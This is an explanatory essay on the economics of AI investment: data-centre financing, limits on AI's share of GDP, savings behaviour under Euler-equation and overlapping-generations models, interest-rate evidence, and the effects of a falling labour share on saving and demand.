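A company pays for a data centre up front but earns income from it over several years. Borrowing can start a feedback loop by letting the company build the next data centre without waiting for that income. Like railway companies, which had to lay track before they could sell tickets, a company building data centres can have negative free cash flow without failing.

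Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers' capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%, with the two becoming equal around the third quarter of 2026. If these rates continued, the companies would need outside money for 28% of their investment a year later, 48% after two years and 62% after three. If both amounts were $800 billion in 2026, the companies would invest $3.9 trillion in 2029 and have to raise $2.4 trillion of it that year. Analysts expect a smaller gap between investment and operating cash flow. Murugaboopathy and Dogra, in *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure*, calculate from consensus forecasts that investment will rise by $1.57 for each extra dollar of operating cash flow between 2025 and 2027.

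For AI investment to fund its own growth, the equipment must earn enough to cover its replacement, investors' returns and the purchase of more equipment. If a group of data centres costs $100 billion, with 65% spent on servers that last six years and the rest on buildings that last 20, replacing them costs an average of about $12.6 billion a year. Investors who want 7%, roughly what Oracle now pays on ten-year bonds, receive another $7 billion. The data centres must therefore earn about $20 billion a year after running costs before they can pay for any expansion. To grow by 30% a year from their own earnings, they would have to earn about $50 billion, or $43 billion if the investors reinvested all their interest.

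The world as a whole has no outside lender, so every dollar invested in a data centre comes from someone's saving and could have paid for a house or a government bond instead. Financial markets can move saving from other uses to AI, but total output limits the amount available.

### The ceiling on the investment share

AI investment cannot keep doubling as a share of GDP for long. If it starts at 2% of GDP and the share doubles every year, it reaches 32% after four years and 64% after five. A sixth doubling would take it above 100%.

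The limit would begin to matter before 32%. All private fixed investment in the US, including housing, is about 17% of GDP in Wachter and Wachter's data, so AI investment of 16% would nearly equal that total. Any further increase would have to come mainly from consumption, government spending or foreign lenders.

Slower growth in AI spending would delay reaching the ceiling by only a few years. If AI spending grows by 70% a year and GDP by 5%, both in current dollars, AI spending's share of GDP rises from 2% to 32% in just under six years. The worldwide share starts lower, at 0.9%, and would reach 32% in a little over five years if it doubled annually.

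Once AI investment stops rising as a share of output, it can grow only as fast as output, and computing capacity can grow faster only if chips get cheaper or better. If output grew by 3% a year and the price of computation kept halving every two and a half years, new capacity would grow about 1.36-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, so a tenfold increase would take seven and a half years instead of two and a half.

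This ceiling does not rule out explosive growth. If AI had already raised output growth to 30% a year, investment could grow by 30% a year at a constant share of output, and new capacity by about 70%. A rising share lets AI investment outpace output only for a limited period. By the end of that period, AI must be adding enough to output to sustain the growth, or research must be able to accelerate without more spending. The second condition does not seem to hold yet. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to accelerate without growth in computing or staff. They roughly estimate that each point has recently made research 9% more productive, although this effect appears to be rising.

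Forecasters expect the share to level off long before it reaches 32%. Goldman Sachs projects 2.5% of US GDP in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028, and Slok reports a consensus of about 3% a year for hyperscalers from 2027 to 2029. If these forecasts are right, growth in computing will slow within about two years for lack of additional spending, even though the share could still rise much further.

### Models that choose the investment path

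*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) calculates how much a society ought to invest in AI. It uses DICE-AI, an extension of the DICE model of the climate and the economy. In the model, a planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI and emissions cuts to make people as well off as possible over time. AI capital speeds up innovation and automates tasks, but uses a lot of energy.

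| Assumed effect of AI | Growth in GDP per person, 2100 | Best AI investment share, weak climate policy | Best share, warming below 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to earlier information technology | about 2.1% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Similar to the Industrial Revolution | 4.1% | 5.1% | 12.7% |

*Investment shares are percentages of world output in 2100.*

Stricter climate policy raises the best share of output to invest in AI because warming damages the economy and so reduces the return on AI capital. In the information-technology case with weak climate policy, the planner invests about 2% of output in 2050, roughly double the present world share. But the best share depends mostly on how productive AI is assumed to be, and even the Industrial Revolution case is very far from explosive growth. A planner who expected machines to do all work might well choose a much higher share.

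Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI designed GATE, a model published in 2025, to explore such larger effects. It links task automation to available computing power, and investment responds to the expected gains. It also includes adjustment costs, which make a very rapid build-out more expensive than a gradual one and so give investors a reason to spread investment over several years, even when the expected returns from AI are enormous.

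### Are investors spending too much or too little?

Wachter and Wachter use investment to infer how much companies expect productivity to rise. They assume that companies invest until the last dollar just pays for itself. In their model, the capital a company wants is proportional to its productivity, so a surge in investment indicates that the company expects a jump in productivity. The spending projected for 2027 implies a jump by a factor of about 2.7 in the AI sector, which alone would add about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. With further jumps, the addition could reach 58 points, or about 12% a year over four years, which would be extraordinary but well short of explosive growth.

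This calculation shows what investors would have to believe for their spending to make sense, but not whether they are right, since a bubble would produce the same investment data.

Order books provide better evidence of demand. 王 reports that Microsoft has $677 billion of contracted business still to deliver, 73% more than a year ago, and that it spent less than planned last quarter because suppliers delivered some computing capacity late. If customers are waiting for capacity, companies may be building too little. Goldman Sachs says that even much higher spending in 2027 would remain within the range of earlier technology booms.

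Critics question how solid this demand is. In *The Hater's Guide To AI Debt (Part 1)* (2026), Zitron argues that the hyperscalers are earning little cash from AI and may be losing money on it. A contract is also worth only what the customer can pay, and many of the largest contracts are with a few AI developers. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that investors are exposed to a small number of tenants, to equipment that may become obsolete, and to debts that are hard to see from outside. The paper also cites research suggesting that competition for future profits can lead companies to make exceptionally large investments.

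Both sides could be partly right. Competition may push down the price of computing, so customers gain a great deal while the owners of data centres lose money. More investment would then be worthwhile for society just when lenders wanted to provide less. Late revenue would be particularly damaging because the equipment has such a short life. If customers arrive three years late, a server has used up half its expected life, while a railway still has decades to recover its costs.

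## Whether people would stop saving as they grow rich

Companies and lenders can raise AI's share of output for a few years, but an explosion would require people to keep saving after they had become many times richer. A high return on capital encourages saving because each dollar saved buys more later, but it also encourages spending now because people who expect to be rich will need the extra dollar less.

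The size of the second effect depends on the curvature of utility (η). If a person's consumption rises by 1%, the value they place on an extra dollar falls by about η%. If their consumption doubles, they value an extra dollar half as much as before when η is 1, a quarter as much when η is 2, and about 3% as much when η is 5. People may also prefer to consume sooner for its own sake, and ρ is the rate at which they discount the future for this reason.

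### The Euler equation

A household that plans ahead moves spending between years until moving another dollar would gain it nothing. A dollar spent today is then worth exactly as much to the household as a dollar invested, left to earn a return and spent later. Economists call this condition the Euler equation. In its simplest form it is

growth of consumption = (return − ρ)/η.

If the return is above ρ, the household postpones some spending and its consumption grows over time. The higher η is, the less spending it postpones.

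In the economy with Y = AK and no depreciation, the return on a machine is A, so consumption grows at the rate (A − ρ)/η. Output grows at the rate sA. In the long run the two rates must be equal, because otherwise consumption would either outgrow output or shrink to a negligible part of it. Setting them equal gives the savings rate that people would choose:

s = (1 − ρ/A)/η.

With A at 30% and ρ at 2%, people save 47% of output if η is 2 and 19% if η is 5.

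| η | Savings rate | Growth | A needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 28% | 32% |
| 2 | 47% | 14% | 62% |
| 5 | 19% | 5.6% | 152% |

As machines become more productive, ρ/A approaches zero and the savings rate approaches 1/η. However high the return becomes, people with an η of 2 end up saving half of their income and people with an η of 5 a fifth.

The savings rate in this formula rises with the return at every value of η, even when a higher return leads people to spend more relative to their wealth. If η is 2 and A rises from 10% to 30%, people increase their annual consumption from 6% of their capital to 16%. But their income triples, so the share of it they save still rises from 40% to 47%.

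In the earlier example with 5% depreciation, the economy shrank if people saved less than 15% of output. Households that follow the Euler equation would save more than that. Their return after depreciation is about 28%, so at an η of 5 they choose growth of 5.3% a year, which requires saving 31% of output. They let capital shrink only if the return after depreciation is below ρ.

### Machines that keep improving

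The savings rate of 19% at an η of 5 produces growth of 5.6%, far from an explosion. But this result depends on A staying fixed. Trammell and Korinek show that if A keeps rising at a steady rate, saving cannot fall quickly enough to stop superexponential growth, as long as η is below some limit.

Their argument rearranges the Euler equation to compare consumption at two dates. If R is the value after t years of a dollar invested today, with all returns reinvested, then

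consumption in year t / consumption today = (e^(−ρt) × R)^(1/η).

When A is constant, R grows exponentially. When A grows exponentially, R grows as the exponential of an exponential, because the dollar compounds at a rate that is also compounding. Raising R to the power 1/η divides the growth rate of consumption by η, but η is fixed, so that rate still rises without limit.

The table shows how this works if A starts at 30% and rises by 5% a year, with ρ at 2% and no depreciation.

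| η | Savings rate at the start | Savings rate in the long run | Years until consumption grows by 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 34% | 50% | 15 |
| 5 | 4% | 20% | 32 |
| 10 | −5% | 10% | 46 |

People who foresee better machines save less at first. At an η of 5, they initially save 4% of output, compared with 19% if they expected A to stay at 30%. At an η of 10, they would run down their capital for a while, assuming they could consume it. The savings rate then recovers as the return rises. Each doubling of η delays the explosion by about 14 years, which is how long A takes to double.

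The calculation takes the rise in A as given. If better machines depend on funded research, an initial savings rate near zero could slow the improvement that the later recovery depends on.

### Curvature that rises with consumption

In the one exception Trammell and Korinek allow, growth need not become superexponential if η rises without bound, and fast enough, as people get richer.

A ceiling on well-being would not by itself make people stop saving. Every constant η above 1 already implies such a ceiling, a level that no amount of consumption can lift people above. At an η of 2, a household whose consumption rises tenfold has obtained 90% of all the benefit it could ever get from consuming more, and an extra dollar is worth only a hundredth of what it was. With a return of 30%, however, consumption takes about 16 years to rise tenfold, and in that time a dollar of savings grows to about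 $139. After discounting at 2% a year, this counts as $100, which exactly offsets the fall in the value of each dollar. The household therefore keeps saving 47% of its income as its well-being approaches the ceiling.

Saving does fade away under exponential utility, a standard formula in which each additional $10,000 of yearly consumption reduces the value of a further dollar by the same percentage. Curvature is then proportional to consumption. We can write it as η = ac, where c is consumption and a is a constant, and put this into the Euler equation:

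change in c / c = (A − ρ)/(ac), so that change in c = (A − ρ)/a.

Consumption now rises by the same number of dollars every year instead of the same percentage. To supply that increase, the household needs to add only a fixed number of machines each year, and their cost takes up a shrinking share of its income. The table compares this household with one whose η stays at 2, again with A fixed at 30% and ρ at 2%.

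| Year | Consumption, η constant at 2 | Consumption, exponential utility | η, exponential utility | Savings rate, exponential utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 32% |
| 10 | 406 | 240 | 4.8 | 16% |
| 50 | 110,000 | 800 | 16 | 6% |
| 100 | 120 million | 1,500 | 30 | 3% |

Both households start with the same consumption, the same curvature and equally productive machines. After a century, one consumes 15 times its starting amount and the other more than a million times.

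Even exponential utility does not stop growth if A keeps rising. If A grows by 5% a year, consumption eventually grows by about 5% a year too, which is faster than today but slow for an explosion. The outcome depends on how fast curvature, η, rises with consumption. If η rises by 1% whenever consumption rises by 1%, consumption ends up growing as fast as A. If η rises by only 0.1%, consumption ends up growing ten times as fast as A, or 50% a year in this example, which is explosive by the usual definition but no longer accelerating. If η rises only in line with the logarithm of consumption, growth accelerates without limit. And if A itself grows superexponentially, so does consumption, even with exponential utility.

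The exception therefore requires the value of an extra dollar to fall much more steeply at high incomes than at today's incomes, which is a stronger condition than rich people feeling they have enough.

### A singularity with households that choose their saving

Trammell and Korinek's argument leaves open whether people would save enough if their own saving caused machines to improve. *Data-Driven Automation* models this case. In the model, economic activity generates data as a by-product, data make capital more productive, and data never wear out. Each 1% increase in data raises the productivity of capital by ε%, where ε is between 0 and 1, so data have diminishing returns.

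The first step of the proof is the result mentioned earlier, which requires a savings rate that stays above some positive minimum. The second replaces the assumed savings rate with households that follow the Euler equation at a constant η. It starts from the guess that their savings rate settles at a positive number and then finds the number that is consistent with this guess. Close to the singularity, depreciation and ρ are negligible next to the return A. Capital and data both grow at the rate sA, so output grows at (1 + ε)sA, while consumption grows at A/η. These rates are equal if

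s = 1/[(1 + ε)η].

This is positive for any finite η, so the condition in the first step holds and the singularity occurs. When ε is 0.3, people save 38% of output if η is 2 and 15% if η is 5. They save less than the share 1/η that people save in the simpler economy because rising productivity provides part of the growth.

The same formula applies to the economy in which productivity rises with capital directly, if machine owners earn a return of A and we ignore depreciation and discounting. The time until the singularity is proportional to η. If output starts at a third of capital, the singularity arrives after 26 years when η is 2 and after 65 years when η is 5.

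The proof shows that an optimal path with a singularity exists, but does not rule out other paths. It also depends on constant curvature. If η rose without bound, the savings rate near the singularity would tend to zero, and the proof's first step would no longer apply. An explosion would still be possible if the savings rate fell slowly enough.

### What is known about curvature

Most published estimates of η come from observing how much people shift their consumption when returns change. *Cross-Country Heterogeneity in Intertemporal Substitution* (Havranek, Horvath and colleagues, 2015) collected 2,735 estimates of 1/η. The average was about 0.5, which corresponds to an η of 2, but the estimates varied widely. Applied work mostly uses similar values. For example, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) assumes 2, and *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative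 AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes 1.

There is little evidence that η rises with wealth. Havranek and colleagues found that people in richer countries and people who own financial assets are more willing to shift consumption over time, which implies a lower η.

Data on saving support the same conclusion. Ludwig Straub and colleagues grouped American households by the decade in which the head of the household was born, according to Harvard Magazine. Within each group, the top 10% of earners saved a share of their income 10 to 20 percentage points higher than everyone else did. Comparing people of similar age matters because people tend to earn and save most in middle age. *The Saving Glut of the Rich* (Mian, Straub and Sufi, 2020) uses tax records going back to 1963 to show that saving by the top 1% has surged since the 1980s.

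None of this evidence comes from anyone as rich as the average person would be after a growth explosion. Average incomes in the richest countries are perhaps a hundred times those in the poorest, but growth of 30% a year would multiply incomes by a thousand in 26 years and by a million in 53. The evidence makes a constant η of around 2 a reasonable starting point, but curvature could start to rise at incomes beyond the observed range. The rich may also save for reasons that would disappear if everyone became rich, such as status or influence over others.

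### When savers differ

The calculations so far treat everyone as one household. But people differ in η and ρ, and those who save more come to own more of the capital.

Suppose that 1% of capital belongs to people whose holdings grow by 15% a year, while the owners of the other 99% consume all their returns, so their holdings stay constant. The savers own half of all capital after about 31 years. Total capital grows by only 0.15% a year at first, then by 2.5% after 20 years, 7.5% after 31 and over 13% after 45. If the savers started with 0.01% of capital instead, they would need about 61 years to own half.

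The savings rate of the whole economy therefore moves towards the rate of its most patient owners. The exception holds only if rising curvature affects almost everyone, since a small minority with constant curvature would eventually own most of the machines. This takes longer when the groups are more alike. With A at 30%, people with an η of 2 increase their wealth by 14% a year and people with an η of 5 by 5.6%, so a 1% minority with an η of 2 would need 55 years to match the total wealth of a majority with an η of 5.

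This kind of selection requires saving habits to persist after the savers die, but their heirs may prefer to spend. Companies that retain their profits could keep accumulating for longer than any person, although their shareholders can offset this by selling shares and consuming the proceeds.

Automation might also move income to high savers directly, without waiting for them to outgrow everyone else. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026), workers spend all their wages and capitalists own all the capital. Capitalists value wealth for its own sake, in addition to what it can buy, and this changes their Euler equation (with η at 1) to

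growth of consumption = return − ρ + θc,

where θ is the strength of their desire for wealth. The extra term grows with consumption, so richer capitalists accept lower returns. In the long run they are content to hold wealth W at an interest rate of ρ/(1 + θW). With ρ at 2%, for example, a fortune large enough to make θW equal to 1 would bring the rate down to 1%.

Since AI labour earns income for capitalists, more AI capital leads to more saving, which can finance a larger capital stock. Caballero finds that the economy can settle at either a low or a high level of capital. It moves from the low level to the high one only if investors overestimate the returns on AI until they have installed enough capital for the high level to sustain itself. This is a model of a boom rather than an explosion, because the economy can absorb only a limited amount of AI labour and growth eventually ends. But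 capitalists in the model save more as they get richer, which is the opposite of the usual worry.

Other shifts in ownership could reduce saving. Trammell and Korinek mention models in which retirees, who want to spend rather than save, hold most of the capital.

### Fear of losing everything

People may also save less because they doubt that they will be able to enjoy the proceeds. Suppose there is a constant probability p each year that a saver dies in a catastrophe or that a government seizes all private capital. In either case an extra dollar saved turns out to be worthless to its owner. The Euler equation for as long as the loss has not happened becomes

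growth of consumption = (return − p − ρ)/η.

With A at 30%, ρ at 2% and η at 2, an annual risk of 5% reduces the savings rate from 47% to 38% and growth from 14% to 11.5%. A risk of 10% reduces them to 30% and 9%. People stop adding to their capital only if the risk reaches 28% a year.

A fixed risk matters less as machines improve. If A rises to 100%, people who face a 5% risk save 46.5% of output, close to the half they would save in the long run without it. Fear could stop an explosion only if the danger grew along with the return. That could happen, because the AI systems that made capital productive might also make catastrophe more likely, and more valuable machines would be more tempting to confiscate.

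Taxes take a share of the return, so their effect on saving, unlike that of a fixed risk, doesn't shrink as productivity rises. If a government takes half of all returns and spends the money on consumption, the savings rate tends to 1/(2η) instead of 1/η, which is 25% instead of 50% when η is 2. Growth is still superexponential if A keeps rising, because half of a return that rises without limit also rises without limit. If the government invested the money instead, it could save more than the owners would have.

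### Saving in anticipation

People can respond to AI before it transforms the economy, and their response could raise or lower saving in the years when AI companies need the money.

Maresca models households that expect AI to replace all human labour at some uncertain date, when productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. In one version, each household receives an equal share of the AI labour, whatever its wealth. Households then cut their saving, and for the first 5 to 12 years they run down capital to consume more than the economy produces. They do this because they will receive their share of the new riches without having saved for it, and because their savings earn only ordinary returns until the technology arrives.

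In a second version, households receive AI labour in proportion to the wealth they hold when the technology arrives, and they start by saving around 80% of output. One-year interest rates reach about 10% if people expect relatively slow AI progress and 16% if they expect faster progress, compared with 3% in the version without competition. Because all households in the model are identical and save equally, none ends up with a larger share of AI labour. Maresca compares the result to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all agreed to save less.

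Maresca concedes that savings rates this high are extreme. Borrowing limits would reduce them, as would the many people who do not think about AI at all. The model also fixes the total amount of AI labour and the probability of its arrival each year, so saving cannot build more AI workers or bring them sooner. If saving could pay for data centres, some of this competitive saving would be productive rather than wasted. Still, comparing the two versions shows that people have a reason to save less if they expect to share in AI wealth automatically, and a strong reason to save more if they think they must own capital to get any of it.

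### What interest rates show

If expected riches made people reluctant to save, interest rates should already reflect it. Rearranging the Euler equation gives

return = ρ + η × growth of consumption,

so at an η of 2 each additional percentage point of expected growth adds two points to the interest rate. Fear of extinction also raises it, by adding to ρ. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish develop this argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). In a related essay, *AGI and the EMH* (2023), they point out that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years are low. They conclude that either markets do not expect transformative AI within that time or markets are badly wrong.

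The simple equation fits present interest rates poorly, however. With ρ and η both at 2 and consumption growing by 2% a year, it predicts a real rate of 6%. Rachel (2025) estimates that the natural real interest rate, the level around which rates tend to settle, is now between 0% and 1.2%, though AI is among the forces that could raise it. People seem to save more in safe assets than the equation implies, perhaps because they are uncertain about the future or want wealth for its own sake. The equation better fits the returns on company shares, which have historically earned about 6 percentage points more than safe bonds.

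Market reactions to AI news do not fit the simple equation either. Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bond yields around 30 major model releases by leading laboratories between November 2022 and December 2025. Average yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases that coincided with forecasters on the website Metaculus bringing forward their expected date for general AI. Yields changed little around the other 13.

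Taken literally, the equation would mean that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points over all 30 releases. It seems unlikely that investors saw AI progress as such bad news for growth. Another reading is that each release lowered the chance of extinction, or of an abundance so great that money stops mattering, by about 0.1 percentage points a year, which is hard to believe of releases that brought general AI closer.

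Andrews and Farboodi discuss several alternatives, two of which concern who saves. If AI makes wealthy people wealthier, and wealthy people save more, good news about AI increases the demand for bonds and lowers yields, as in Caballero's account of the long run. Alternatively, bondholders may save more because they expect AI to reduce their wages. A third possibility is that faster growth would make US government debt safer, but the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases. The data are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

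If either of the first two is right, low interest rates are compatible with very fast growth. Maresca reaches this conclusion in a later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the paper's model, people differ in what they own, and growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return on shares rises from 6 to over 20 percentage points, so most of the reward for saving goes to those who own the machines.

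## What a falling wage share does to saving and spending

Automation can lower the labour share, the part of national income that workers receive, by moving income from workers to the owners of machines. If the owners save much less of this income than workers did, too little money may be left for new machines. If they save much more, firms may be unable to sell what their machines make.

### The labour share by 2030

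*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calculates how far the US labour share could fall by the start of 2030. The paper, which the AI developer Anthropic published through its research institute, compares three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In each scenario, AI takes over some cognitive work, such as management, sales and office jobs, but robotics does not advance rapidly.

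| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Capital stock | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |

*Changes are relative to a US economy without AI.*

Workers as a group do not become poorer in any of these scenarios. Even in the extreme one, they earn about as much in total as they would without AI, because GDP grows enough to offset their smaller share. Cognitive workers together earn 31% less, and other workers gain nearly the same amount. Almost all of the extra output goes to the owners of capital, so the effect on saving and spending depends mostly on what those owners do with it.

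The scenarios also require a lot of saving. Without AI, US capital in the model is worth 3.5 years of output, so a 56% larger stock would add almost two years of output. Firms would have to build most of this extra capital in three and a half years, investing more than half of GDP a year on top of ordinary investment. The extra investment is about 14% of GDP a year in the substantial scenario. In the modest scenario it is about 2%, which is close to what the US is spending on AI now.

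Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock rises by 3% for each 1% rise in the price of renting capital, rather than modeling the decisions to save that would pay for the new capital. They concede that this is a larger increase than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, but argue that companies can raise money for computing equipment on world markets. Workers' wages depend heavily on how much other people save. If the capital stock rises by only 1% for each 1% rise in the price, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario shrinks from 32% to 21%, and the average wage ends up 9% below its no-AI path instead of 10% above it.

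### How the savings rate changes

The national savings rate is an average of workers' and owners' savings rates, weighted by their shares of income:

s = labour share × workers' savings rate + capital share × owners' savings rate

The table applies this to two invented economies that start with the same savings rate.

| Labour share | Savings rate if workers save 10% and owners 40% | Savings rate if workers save 30% and owners 10% |
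|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22% | 22% |
| 56.1% | 23% | 21% |
| 45.2% | 26% | 19% |
| 5% | 39% | 11% |

The labour shares in the 2030 scenarios change the savings rate by only a few percentage points, but near-complete automation changes it enough to determine whether the economy grows. The earlier examples assumed that output is a third of capital and that 5% of capital wears out each year. On those assumptions, with a labour share of 5%, the economy with thrifty owners grows by about 8% a year, while the economy with thrifty workers shrinks by about 1% a year because its people no longer save enough to replace worn-out capital.

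### When workers do the saving

Workers might be the main savers because people save for retirement out of their wages. *The Best of Times, the Worst of Times* points out that young people's main asset is their labour, while older people own most of the financial wealth. Robots that raise profits and lower wages therefore shift income from people who are building up savings to people who are spending theirs.

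*Robots Are Us*, by Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo Lagarda and Jeffrey Sachs, models this process. Kotlikoff's *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* explains the model in plain language. It is an overlapping-generations model, in which people work in one period of their lives and retire in the next, so young workers and old retirees live side by side. The young save part of their wages, and these savings become the next period's capital. The old spend everything they have and leave nothing to their children. Firms make goods from capital and computer code, and the young earn a living by writing code or by providing personal services that machines cannot.

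The model begins with an improvement that makes code last longer. Demand for programmers rises because their code will be useful for years, and their higher wages draw people out of services. The young earn more and save more, which provides more capital and raises output. But as old code accumulates, firms have less reason to pay for new code. Many programmers go back to services, which pushes down wages there too. The young then save less, the next generation has less capital, and wages fall further.

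Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, reports two simulations of this model, which differ in how much the young save.

| Young people's saving propensity | Short-run result | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | National income rises by 7.8% | Income 4.2% below its starting point, capital down 65%, wages down 25%, welfare down 16.5% |
| 0.85 | Welfare rises | Welfare stays permanently higher |

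*In the low-saving run, the parameter for how much code survives into the next period rises from 0 to 0.7.*

In the low-saving run, capital falls by much more than wages, so lower wages cannot be the whole explanation. Part of the reason is presumably that existing code has become a valuable asset, and people who buy a claim on it have less money left for machines. This would also explain why a high saving propensity protects the economy, since people who save more can buy both the claims and the machines. Income falls by only 4% even though almost two-thirds of the capital is gone, because better code makes up for most of the loss.

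A simpler calculation shows how large the effect could be in the 2030 scenarios. Suppose that physical capital earns a third of income, that workers save a fixed fraction of their wages and that nobody else saves. Each generation's capital is then proportional to the labour share multiplied by output. Output eventually settles at a level proportional to

productivity^1.5 × (labour share)^0.5

If the labour share falls from 60% to 45.2%, productivity must rise by 10% to keep output from falling. In the extreme scenario it rises by 13%, so output would settle about 5% higher, compared with 21% with an unchanged labour share, and the economy would have about a fifth less capital than before. In the substantial scenario output would settle 1% higher instead of 5%. Even on this pessimistic assumption about saving, AI raises output in the long run, but most of the gain disappears.

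Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) find in *Robots* that small advances in technology can leave future generations worse off while large ones leave them better off, at least for some values of the model's parameters. Small advances can do harm because a machine only slightly cheaper than a worker takes away the whole wage but adds very little output. Harm is also more likely when people save little.

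Skills can disappear in a similar way, even if nobody saves less money. In *Immiserizing Automation*, Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) model careers in which people take junior jobs partly to learn to do senior ones. If AI is only just productive enough for firms to use it for junior tasks, fewer people train, and in the long run output falls because there are fewer experienced workers. If AI is much more productive, output rises. Existing senior workers gain in either case because their skills become scarcer.

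*Robots Are Us* depends heavily on the assumption that generations are selfish. If parents cared about their children as much as about themselves, they would pass on their gains from AI as bequests, and the next generation would have inherited capital in place of good wages. In models where people in effect live forever, a shortage of capital also corrects itself, because scarce capital earns a high return, which encourages saving. Kotlikoff considers such models unrealistic and cites the public debts and environmental damage that older generations leave behind. But many wealthy people leave large fortunes, and those fortunes make up a large part of the capital.

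The process is also slow. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, and explosive growth could multiply output thousands of times in that span. Low saving by the young therefore seems more likely to prevent an explosion from starting than to stop one in progress.

### When owners do the saving

In *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2017) criticise overlapping-generations models for assuming that wage earners do all the saving, when most ordinary American workers live pay cheque to pay cheque. In their own model, workers spend everything they earn, and capitalists save and invest. Robots replace workers but make traditional capital, such as buildings, more productive, because a factory with more robots can use more floor space.

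In this model, automation raises long-run income per person by 30% to 240%. When robots are very close substitutes for people, the robots account for only 6% to 16% of the gain. The rest comes from feedback between two kinds of capital, robots and buildings, because more of either makes the other more profitable. Capitalists pay for both out of their growing incomes, so a lower labour share never leaves the economy short of saving.

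Workers' real wages fall at first and eventually recover as traditional capital accumulates, but the recovery often takes 20 to 50 years or more. If robots can replace people perfectly, wages never return to their starting level, the labour share tends to zero, and capital and output keep growing indefinitely. This case is close to the Y = AK economy.

The American data described earlier, in which high earners save a larger share of their income, fit this model better than *Robots Are Us*. Companies that retain their profits add to the owners' saving. Neither model describes everyone, since many retirees draw on their capital and many workers save through pensions. But a fall in the labour share would probably raise the savings rate.

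### When owners neither spend nor invest

Extra saving helps growth only if someone invests it. Imas, an economist, illustrates the danger with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants at most 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When machines take over the fishing, the fishermen pick coconuts instead and can afford more fish than before. When machines take over the coconut picking too, the workers have no wages to spend. The owners want only 200 items a day between them, although their machines could supply 10,000.

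The model behind this story assumes that spending determines output. Firms produce only what customers will buy and leave any other machines idle. Part of consumption does not depend on income, and Imas calls this baseline consumption. The rest depends on the marginal propensity to consume, which is the part of an extra dollar that a household spends. Each dollar that someone spends becomes income for someone else, who spends part of it in turn. Adding up these rounds gives

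output = baseline consumption / (1 − average marginal propensity to consume)

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Workers' propensity to consume | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Owners' propensity to consume | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average propensity to consume | 0.62 | 0.235 |
| Baseline consumption | 38 | 40 |
| Output | 100 | 52 |

The average propensity to consume before AI is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20, or 0.62. Afterwards it is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20, or 0.235, because owners now receive almost all the income. Output falls from 38/0.38, or 100, to 40/0.765, or about 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

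A much smaller fall in the labour share would also reduce output in this model. With baseline consumption at 40, output shrinks whenever the labour share is below 57%. The substantial scenario for 2030 would reduce output by 2% and the extreme one by 17%, whereas Korinek and colleagues predict gains of 8% and 32%.

These results depend partly on the assumption that lower prices raise consumption only slightly. Imas supposes that prices fall by 30%, which would let people buy 43% more for the same money, yet baseline consumption rises by only 5%. If it rose by 27%, output would not fall even at the extreme scenario's labour share of 45.2%. At a labour share of 5%, baseline consumption would have to double to keep output from falling.

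Investment in this version is zero before and after AI, so whatever households do not spend drops out of the economy. In reality, a company's spending on a data centre becomes income for chipmakers and construction workers. Imas calls zero investment a strong assumption and uses it only to isolate the effect of moving income between people.

### Investment and the floor under interest rates

A second version adds investment. Before AI, capital is worth three years of output and firms invest 15% of output, which is just enough to replace the 5% of capital that wears out each year. Households spend 62 out of an income of 100 and firms invest 15, so baseline consumption must be 23 to bring total spending to 100.

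After AI, households spend only 23.5 out of the same income. If baseline consumption stays at 23, firms would have to invest 53.5 to keep output at 100. If they keep investing only enough to replace worn-out capital, output falls to 23/(1 − 0.235 − 0.15), or about 37, and the capital stock shrinks in proportion. The slump is deeper than in the version without investment because firms that sell less also buy less equipment.

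Lower interest rates could prevent this. When people want to save more than firms want to borrow, lenders compete for borrowers and rates fall, which makes more projects worth funding. The natural interest rate is the one at which firms would invest everything that people save at full output. But people can hold cash, which pays no interest, so they will not lend at rates far below zero. If the natural rate is lower than lenders will accept, output falls instead, until people are too poor to save more than firms will invest.

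Falling prices are an uncertain remedy because they let people buy more with the money they have but also make debts harder to repay. If the interest rate is zero and prices fall by 3% a year, a borrower in effect pays 3% interest.

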